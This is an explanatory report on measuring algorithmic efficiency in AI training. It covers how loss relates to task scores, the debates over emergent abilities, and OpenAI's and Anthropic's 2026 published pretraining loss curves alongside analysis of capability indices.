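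In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) converted the improvement from reasoning training into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training and was probably the model o1 was based on. Using an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. A comparison of two Claude models gave a multiple between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

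Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain in the Claude models to training and half to longer output. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without the newer model's extended thinking mode, which made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. But even without that mode, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they credit to training may come from longer answers. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the improvement to the extra computation used to generate longer answers.

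Converting scores into compute is reasonable on tests where the older models already did fairly well. Suppose that ten times more pretraining compute triples the odds of a correct answer. If GPT-4o scored 50%, a reasoning model that scored 75% would have a gain of 10, and one that scored 90% would have a gain of 100. The result depends on the assumed curve, but researchers can check the part of the curve where both models fall.

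The conversion gives very little information about tasks that the older kind of model could not do at any tested budget. An older model that can solve 1% of a set of problems and one that can solve 0.1% would both usually score zero on a test of 30 questions. If a reasoning model then scored 50%, the gain on the same assumptions would be about 15,000 over the 1% model and 1.9 million over the 0.1% model, though the test could hardly distinguish between the two older models. A score of zero also doesn't show whether the older kind of model would ever improve with more compute.

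Gains that large also imply training runs that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg warn that a very large gain may correspond to a "purely fictional" amount of pretraining, because there isn't enough text. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest pretraining runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run takes about 41 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute would take 130 trillion, but 1,000 times the compute would take 1,300 trillion, well above the 200 to 500 trillion that Mohri and colleagues cite for the whole internet. For such tasks, it is more informative to report that reasoning models succeed and older ones don't.

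The gain also varies widely between tasks. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined. The models improved greatly on competition mathematics but barely on guessing where a photograph was taken or on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers.

### Dividing the credit

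Forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a single efficiency gain misattribute the gains from innovations that make more compute usable. In the opening example, the frontier rises because the largest workable run grows from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The usual calculation attributes the whole rise to the hundredfold increase in compute, even though the extra compute would have been useless without the new method. The new method would also have been useless to a developer who never used more than 10^24 FLOP, so any split of the credit between the two requires an arbitrary choice.

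A better description of an efficiency gain would give its size at several compute budgets and the largest run each method can support. It would also count time and data separately from operations, since FlashAttention looks less efficient when only operations are counted. For a reasoning model, it would also name the tasks tested and give the compute used per answer. In Ho and Berg's comparison of Claude models, the gain was roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics, but the newer model wrote at least ten times as much per answer.

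## Does a lower pretraining loss lead to better performance on tasks?

Most studies of training efficiency measure improvements by loss. Whether those improvements raise the highest capability AI can reach depends on how loss relates to scores on tests of practical skill. In controlled studies, a lower loss usually brings better scores when the training data stays the same, but changing the data or the network design can alter this relationship. Loss predicts the average score across many tests much better than the score on any single test.

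### From compute to loss to test scores

Researchers often predict a model's test score in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict loss from training compute, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, called the loss-to-task curve. This curve is often S-shaped because scores start at the level of guessing and cannot rise above a maximum. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every test.

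Take a multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing scores 25%, and suppose that

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(30(x − 0.4)))

where x is the excess loss. The table combines this curve with the old method from the worked cases, whose excess loss is C^(−0.10).

| Excess loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 25.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 28.6% |
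| 0.4 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 96.4% |
| 0.2 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 99.8% |

The loss falls by 0.1 with each row. The first reduction adds 3 points to the score, the next two add 34 each, and the last adds 3. Each reduction also takes a larger increase in compute, from 6 times more for the first to 58 times more for the last.

A new method that made training ten times as efficient at every scale would add about 7 points for a developer with 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 36 points for one with 10^23 and 0.1 points for one with 9.8 × 10^26. The last gain is so small only because the test is too easy for models trained with that much compute. On a harder test, scores would start to rise at a lower loss, and the same efficiency gain might add many points for the largest developer.

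### How well loss predicts scores

The best-known evidence that loss predicts scores comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On all 12 tests, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. Smaller models needed more training to reach a given loss, but once they reached it, they did as well as larger ones.

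On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered school and professional exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and their scores on the four harder tests stayed close to guessing. A laboratory that tried an efficient new method only on models like these would have seen no benefit on those tests, even if the method lowered loss.

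The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that tokenizer. The largest run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest pretraining runs.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict scores before training the model. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and fitted this formula for the average error rate across 17 tests:

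error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. A fit to runs that used a twentieth of the compute predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%. On another of the three collections, the prediction was off by 2.9%. When the largest of the smaller models was left out of the fit, the first prediction was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%, so its accuracy was probably partly luck.

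Predictions for single tests were far worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%. Averages are easier to predict because random variation partly cancels out, and because different tests start to improve at different losses, which smooths out the individual jumps. Gadre and colleagues had also kept only the 17 of 46 tests on which a small model already scored well above chance. This excludes abilities that appear only at a low loss, and those abilities matter most for forecasting what the most capable models can do.

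*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). As loss decreased, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses, but a clearer trend in a group with a wider range of losses. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another that used a different number of answer choices. The 39% therefore describes one set of fairly small models and tests, and better measurement might raise it. Even so, a forecaster can't assume a smooth curve for a particular ability without checking.

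More recent work has looked for steadier measures. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms that scores vary much more than loss, and uses averages over eight tests, along with measures based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Where these measures showed a clear best batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment), it closely matched the one that gave the lowest loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that predicts accuracy directly from compute, without predicting loss first. This can work for a single training recipe once scores are above guessing, but a curve fitted to one recipe can't be used to predict how a new method would perform.

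### Sudden abilities

If abilities appear suddenly, a modest reduction in loss could take the best models from failing at a task to succeeding. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

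*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. With longer answers, the rise is even more abrupt.

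"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Accuracy on four-digit addition seemed to jump as the models grew, but performance improved smoothly when measured by the number of wrong tokens. When tested on enough extra questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

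Du and colleagues responded by testing measures that change gradually. On the exam questions, even the probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, began to improve earlier (lower is better). Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to show that jumps disappear, but Du and colleagues warn that it can improve without any progress on the task. For example, a model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the other three has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it only becomes less confident and gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

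Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument about scoring fully ruled out emergence. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also concludes that gradual measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

A newer explanation for sudden jumps in capability is chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models trained on addition many times from different random starts. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a frontier run, so they could easily mistake a lucky run for evidence that the capability appears at a certain size.

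A jump in task performance can matter even when the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so a user may care only about exact success. But the probabilities can give earlier warning of a jump. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss on the text of the right answer, given the question, and found that it improved smoothly and predictably. In a later study, models of a type called Mamba never beat guessing on one difficult science test, but their loss on the right answers still followed a regular curve.

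### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Two models can have the same loss and different abilities, because average loss counts every token equally, including the many that have little to do with a given task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial languages in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained one model normally and another with an added objective meant to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. The normal model had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on a task about the grammatical structure of sentences. The other model had a loss of 3.206 and scored 83.1%.

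They also considered a table that lists the correct probability of every word. Its loss was the lowest possible, 3.196, but a simple classifier that used its output scored only 71.2%, so predicting words perfectly had not produced the most useful internal description of a sentence. These experiments used models very close to the minimum loss, which models trained on real text have not reached. Liu and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss, but Du and colleagues found no such difference on real text.

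Newer experiments show similar differences in ordinary language models. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) changed how the optimizer combines text from different sources. Usually, the optimizer calculates an adjustment for each of several batches of text, then applies the average of those adjustments. Nexus applies the adjustments one after another to a temporary copy of the model, then uses the copy's total movement to update the real one. This favours parameter values at which the different sources produce similar adjustments, and it uses almost no extra compute.

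In a model with 3 billion parameters, Nexus lowered the loss only from 1.606 to 1.602 but raised the average score on eight tests from 37.1% to 40.3%. Muon, the optimizer that did well in efficiency studies, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average by 2.3 points. At that rate, the loss improvement from Nexus would raise the average by about 0.3 points, a tenth of the measured gain. A stronger version of Nexus had a loss of 1.622, worse than ordinary training, but still had a slightly better average score.

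Most of the gain came from two mathematics tests. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 44% to 59%, while scores on a difficult science test fell by 3 points. Loss on a separate collection of text fell by 0.012, three times as much as the pretraining loss did. Measuring loss on better-chosen text would therefore have revealed part of the improvement.

Differences in network shape can have a similar effect. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a model with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrower layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the weight decay strength with the lowest loss did not always produce the best model after further training on specific tasks.

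Small differences in loss may also have no visible effect on task performance because the models are too weak. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed in loss by 0.017, but their average scores on seven tests were 41.7% and 42.0%. Models of this size score close to chance on several of those tests, so they may be in the range where a lower loss barely raises scores.

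### What changes the curve

Researchers have since tested which parts of a training recipe shift the loss-to-task curve. Many of these studies build on the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues used to predict one loss from another:

L_task = K·(L − E)^κ + E_task

L is the pretraining loss, E is its irreducible part, and E_task is the lowest loss on the task that a model could reach with the same training data. K and κ are fitted constants. As the model improves, returns increase if κ is below 1 and diminish if κ is above 1. For example, with K = 1 and κ = 0.5, lowering the excess loss (L − E) from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the task loss by 0.06, while lowering the excess loss from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the task loss by 0.13.

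Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six collections of text and code. On multiple-choice tests, they often found increasing returns to lowering the pretraining loss. Models trained on little or no code showed diminishing returns when tested on code, and the lowest loss they were predicted to reach on it was well above what training on code could achieve. For a skill like coding, training more efficiently on the same English text would make a model approach a poor limit sooner, while adding code to the training data would change the limit.

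*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) extended this work to more than 6,000 saved model versions. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer shifted it only slightly, as did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, which carries a memory forward instead of using attention. Model size, passage length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The paper concluded that two models trained on the same data to the same loss perform about equally well on tasks. However, the models trained for the paper had only about 420 million parameters, and loss was measured on the right answers to mostly multiple-choice questions, which may miss differences in longer reasoning.

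Average loss per token isn't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. If one model's tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another's cuts it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, both models have a total loss of 500 and predict the passage equally well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore divided the total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

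The text used to measure loss can change how training datasets compare. In the 2025 study of 46 tests, models trained on the web collection C4 and models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag at the same loss. Training on RedPajama had made models better at predicting code, which helped little on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations. A year later, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues used loss to compare network designs, but only with the training data held fixed. They say that research on data probably needs other methods.

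Mixture-of-experts models show that architecture can matter too. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a series of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts in each layer. Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss and improved scores on factual questions. On mathematical word problems, results improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss kept falling. At the same loss, models that used more compute per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute during answering removed this difference.

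The mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, including parameters in inactive experts, which means about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Factual recall kept improving with more parameters, presumably because larger models can store more facts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss predicted results well on most kinds of task, regardless of how few experts a model used at a time. But on some tasks, models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than their loss suggested, possibly because they did less computation per answer.

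Looped Transformers pass text through the same few layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary Transformers that used the same compute but had separate parameters for every layer. The looped models had a higher pretraining loss and remembered fewer facts, but they came close to the ordinary models on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat them. Comparing only the losses would therefore have understated how well the looped models reason. In one simple experiment, a single layer applied 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, while the same layer applied once almost always failed.

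### Carrying a gain in loss over to tasks

If a new method keeps the same loss-to-task curve, its compute gain is the same whether researchers measure it by loss or by test score. In the earlier example, the old method has an excess loss of 0.4 at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 62.5%. With the same compute, a new method with a tenfold gain would have an excess loss of 0.318 and score 94%, as the old method would with ten times the compute.

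Now suppose the new method reaches that loss with different training data that shifts the curve, so that a model needs a loss 0.1 lower to get any given score. The new model would score only 53%. The old method could match that score with about 0.65 times as much compute, even though it would need ten times as much to match the loss. If the curve instead shifted by 0.1 in the other direction and the loss didn't improve at all, the score would rise from 62.5% to 96%. The gain measured by loss would be 1, but the old method would need about 18 times as much compute to get the same score.

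How well a gain in loss predicts a gain on tasks therefore depends on what changed. When the training data stays the same, gains from better optimizer settings and many changes to dense networks probably carry over to tasks fairly well, though Nexus shows that even an optimizer can have effects that loss doesn't measure. When the data changes, researchers need to measure the gain on tasks directly, as Patel and Han did when they compared datasets from different years. This also applies to a company that tracks its loss on one fixed sample of text while changing its training data.

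Gains from mixture-of-experts models need to be checked separately on reasoning tasks. Tian and colleagues' sevenfold gain carried over to practical tests, but they trained their model on about 57 tokens per parameter, well above the level at which Nakamura and colleagues saw reasoning get worse. A developer who kept adding experts without adding training text could end up with fewer tokens per parameter than that, and might then lower the loss without improving the model's mathematics.

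## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records show about the frontier?

Most experiments on loss and task scores use models far below the frontier, because the companies with the best models rarely publish their losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published theirs. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, as one would expect if its largest training runs used better methods. But capability scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and didn't rise any faster in 2026.

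### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, partly to support shared loss-based limits on development. A base model has finished pretraining but has had no reinforcement learning.

Pachocki argues that AI only appears to be a collection of separate techniques, and that most of them get their intelligence from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a token in fewer bits if the model gave it a high probability. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.31 bits per token (0.91 divided by ln 2), and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10. A million tokens of code would take up 164 kilobytes with the first model and 137 with the second. To compress code that well, a model has to learn regularities such as what a function does and which variable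 comes next.

This view predates the published figures. According to Weights & Biases, the team that built GPT-4.5 also described pretraining as compression and preferred loss to benchmarks. It thought even small improvements in loss could bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, these models typically gave the right token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the chance is about 50%.

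Nothing in the mathematics of loss makes 0.76 or 0.70 special. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues likewise found their threshold of 2.2 only by testing models on both sides of it. A model that produces new mathematics has probably also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so a base model with a loss of 0.76 may not be enough to get those results.

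### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their co-author at the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

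Under a standard scaling law, the decline in loss should have slowed. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the scaling exponent is 0.10, and the loss starts 0.40 above its irreducible level, the excess loss shrinks by 21% a year. Loss then falls by 0.082 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.052 in the third.

For a given exponent and irreducible loss, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to the excess loss multiplied by the number of times effective compute doubles in a year. The excess loss was smaller in 2026 than before, so a sevenfold faster fall requires at least seven times as many doublings. If effective compute had been doubling every year before the break, it would have to grow at least 128-fold a year afterward. If the fall was four to ten times faster, which is METR's range, that minimum would be between 16-fold and about 1,000-fold.

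Forecasters have often assumed that effective training compute was already growing about tenfold a year. Seven times as many doublings would then mean ten-million-fold growth a year, which is not believable. Either the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew much more slowly than tenfold a year before 2026, or one scaling law doesn't describe the whole period.

The losses of individual models support the idea of slow growth. Most of the improvement before 2026 came in one step, the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. Its loss was 0.876, and OpenAI didn't reach that level again until GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already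 achieved.

The break looks smaller when counting only models that set a new record for low loss. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, the record fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, depending on which 2022 version of GPT-3.5 is the starting point. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, the record fell by about 0.07 a year after GPT-4.5. These rates are rough estimates from a few of the models, and including the unreleased model would probably make the recent fall faster. They still show that the sevenfold figure depends on comparing 2026 with an unusually flat period.

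### Better algorithms, late scaling or a flawed measurement?

The most striking explanation is that pretraining research has sped up. OpenAI's post suggests that many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee speaking personally in a comment quoted by thezvi, considers compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

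gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the website LessWrong, argues that a delayed scale-up should be the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, came a model known as Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. That would have been enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the research it had accumulated, and then use chips that it had not yet put to full use.

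This explanation is consistent with efficiency gains having reached the frontier. Two years of accumulated research would include them, and fixing a fault that prevents large runs is also an advance in method. But it implies that the gains developed gradually and arrived together, so forecasters shouldn't extend the pace of 2026 into later years.

Some of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits code into 5% fewer tokens, the average loss per token would rise from 0.910 to 0.958 for a model that predicts the code equally well. Such a change could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

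Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. Since every model predicts the same text, a few unusually easy or hard passages shouldn't affect the comparison much. The choice of text matters more, because if OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss would fall faster on code than on other text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the share of code as an example of what developers may adjust to get further gains.

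### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan replied to OpenAI with a curve of Anthropic's losses. It begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

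Anthropic uses a different set of text, so a flaw in OpenAI's small sample can't account for the faster fall at both companies. The comparison also supports the idea that a delayed scale-up made OpenAI's break so sharp, since OpenAI had the longer pause and the more abrupt recovery. But something else probably contributed, because Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster, without such a pause. Larger training runs may not fully explain that, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

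oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, explains that only the slopes of the two companies' losses can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own code. Even comparing slopes requires caution, because a fall of 0.05 is a bigger achievement on text with little excess loss left than on text with a lot, and neither company knows exactly how much remains.

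### Higher capability at the same loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect later improvements. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but hardly changed loss. The table shows his examples, with figures from oaoage. The scores come from indices like the ECI.

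| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The 22-point gap is large, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the scale used in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

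OpenAI measured the base models, and o1 was probably built on GPT-4o. Two models that share a base have the same pretraining loss by definition, however different their later training, so the equal losses are less surprising than they look. They also don't contradict the experiments in which models with equal losses did about equally well on tasks, because those experiments compared models before reinforcement learning. Pachocki would probably accept this point, since OpenAI notes in its post that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

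Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, but it scored below o1, which had a higher loss. At that rate, matching the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 would have required the loss to fall by about 0.06. One pair of models can't establish a reliable rate, but the estimate gives some idea of how much pretraining progress reasoning training was worth.

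The same thing happened across the industry. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to earlier results and checking its predictions against later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing), the ECI, and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit these three best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

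The acceleration began in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Measuring efficiency by loss alone would have shown almost no gain from GPT-4o to o3. Ho and Berg used test scores to estimate a ninefold gain for o1, but some of that gain probably reflects longer answers rather than more efficient training.

The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on other tasks.

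### A steep fall in loss with no break in capability

In 2026, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. In a METR note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich compare OpenAI's losses with two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own MCI. According to Techkoll, neither index shows a change in trend to match the faster fall in loss. The researchers had thought such a change was plausible because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

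By simple extrapolation, the break should have been large. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall from about 0.90, GPT-5.2's loss, to 0.76 would add about 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart and came out about 14 months apart, which suggests a normal rise of about 17 points a year. The fall in loss would therefore have matched about three years of ordinary progress.

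The note's proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long answer can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this skill as well as the strength of the base model. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

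This could hide a break. Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, better base models contribute 2 of those points and better use of output contributes 13. In 2026, the contributions are 10 and 5. Progress from base models has become five times as fast, but the index still rises in a straight line.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports. Giving every model the same short output limit could test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores should show little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026.

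The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study already provides a little evidence about 2024. It came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress on the test did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. That fits the hypothesis loosely, but Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress.

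The indices may also miss modest changes. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about five months of progress at 17 points a year. If the rate of progress had doubled in February 2026, the frontier would have been about 13 points above its old trend by November, which should be visible. A rate increase of a quarter would have added only about three points. METR also warns, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

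The relation between loss and capability may also have changed. The value of 10 points per 0.028 reduction in loss comes from models without reasoning training at a loss of around 0.9. When loss is already below that level, a further reduction on OpenAI's code might add fewer points. The reduction might also come partly from training on more code and bring little improvement elsewhere.

Industry-wide trends can also combine developments that occurred at different companies in different years. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up only once, so the frontier never reached four times its original pace. Anthropic's acceleration, nostalgebraist suggests, came from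 the same large-scale reinforcement learning that had helped OpenAI earlier, and not from AI agents speeding up research.

If that is right, Anthropic's capability scores began to rise faster before its loss began to fall faster, which would fit the idea that the two improvements have partly separate causes. However, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newest unreleased model, from November 2026, had both a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This may be an early sign that recent gains in pretraining are raising the capability frontier, although better reinforcement learning could also have contributed.

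### Algorithms and compute in the same curve

The lowest loss fell in 2026, so some combination of better methods, better data and more compute improved the best base models. To find how much of the improvement came from efficiency, researchers would first need to convert the fall in loss into effective compute. The table shows this conversion for the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, using several values for the irreducible loss and the scaling exponent.

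| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute, exponent 0.10 | Growth in effective compute, exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.3 | 17-fold | 280-fold |
| 0.5 | 95-fold | 9,000-fold |
| 0.6 | 750-fold | 560,000-fold |

Neither company has published these two values for its test code. An irreducible loss of zero is unrealistic, because nobody could predict every name and comment in a program, but even the other rows differ widely. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold in three and a half years. That total is within the table's range, and so is the total from growth of only about 2.2-fold a year.

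The second step is to divide the growth in effective compute by the growth in physical compute. Suppose effective compute grew 95-fold. If the newer model used 10 times as much training compute as GPT-4, better methods and data account for a 9.5-fold gain, but if it used 95 times as much, they account for none. For this reason, Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date.

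With those figures, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 would be especially useful to compare, because they had similar losses and OpenAI released them more than a year apart. If GPT-5.5 used a fifth of the compute, OpenAI would have made a fivefold gain at its previous lowest loss, but it had already reached that loss with GPT-4.5. Measuring the gain directly at a loss of 0.76 would take a much larger run with GPT-4.5's methods.

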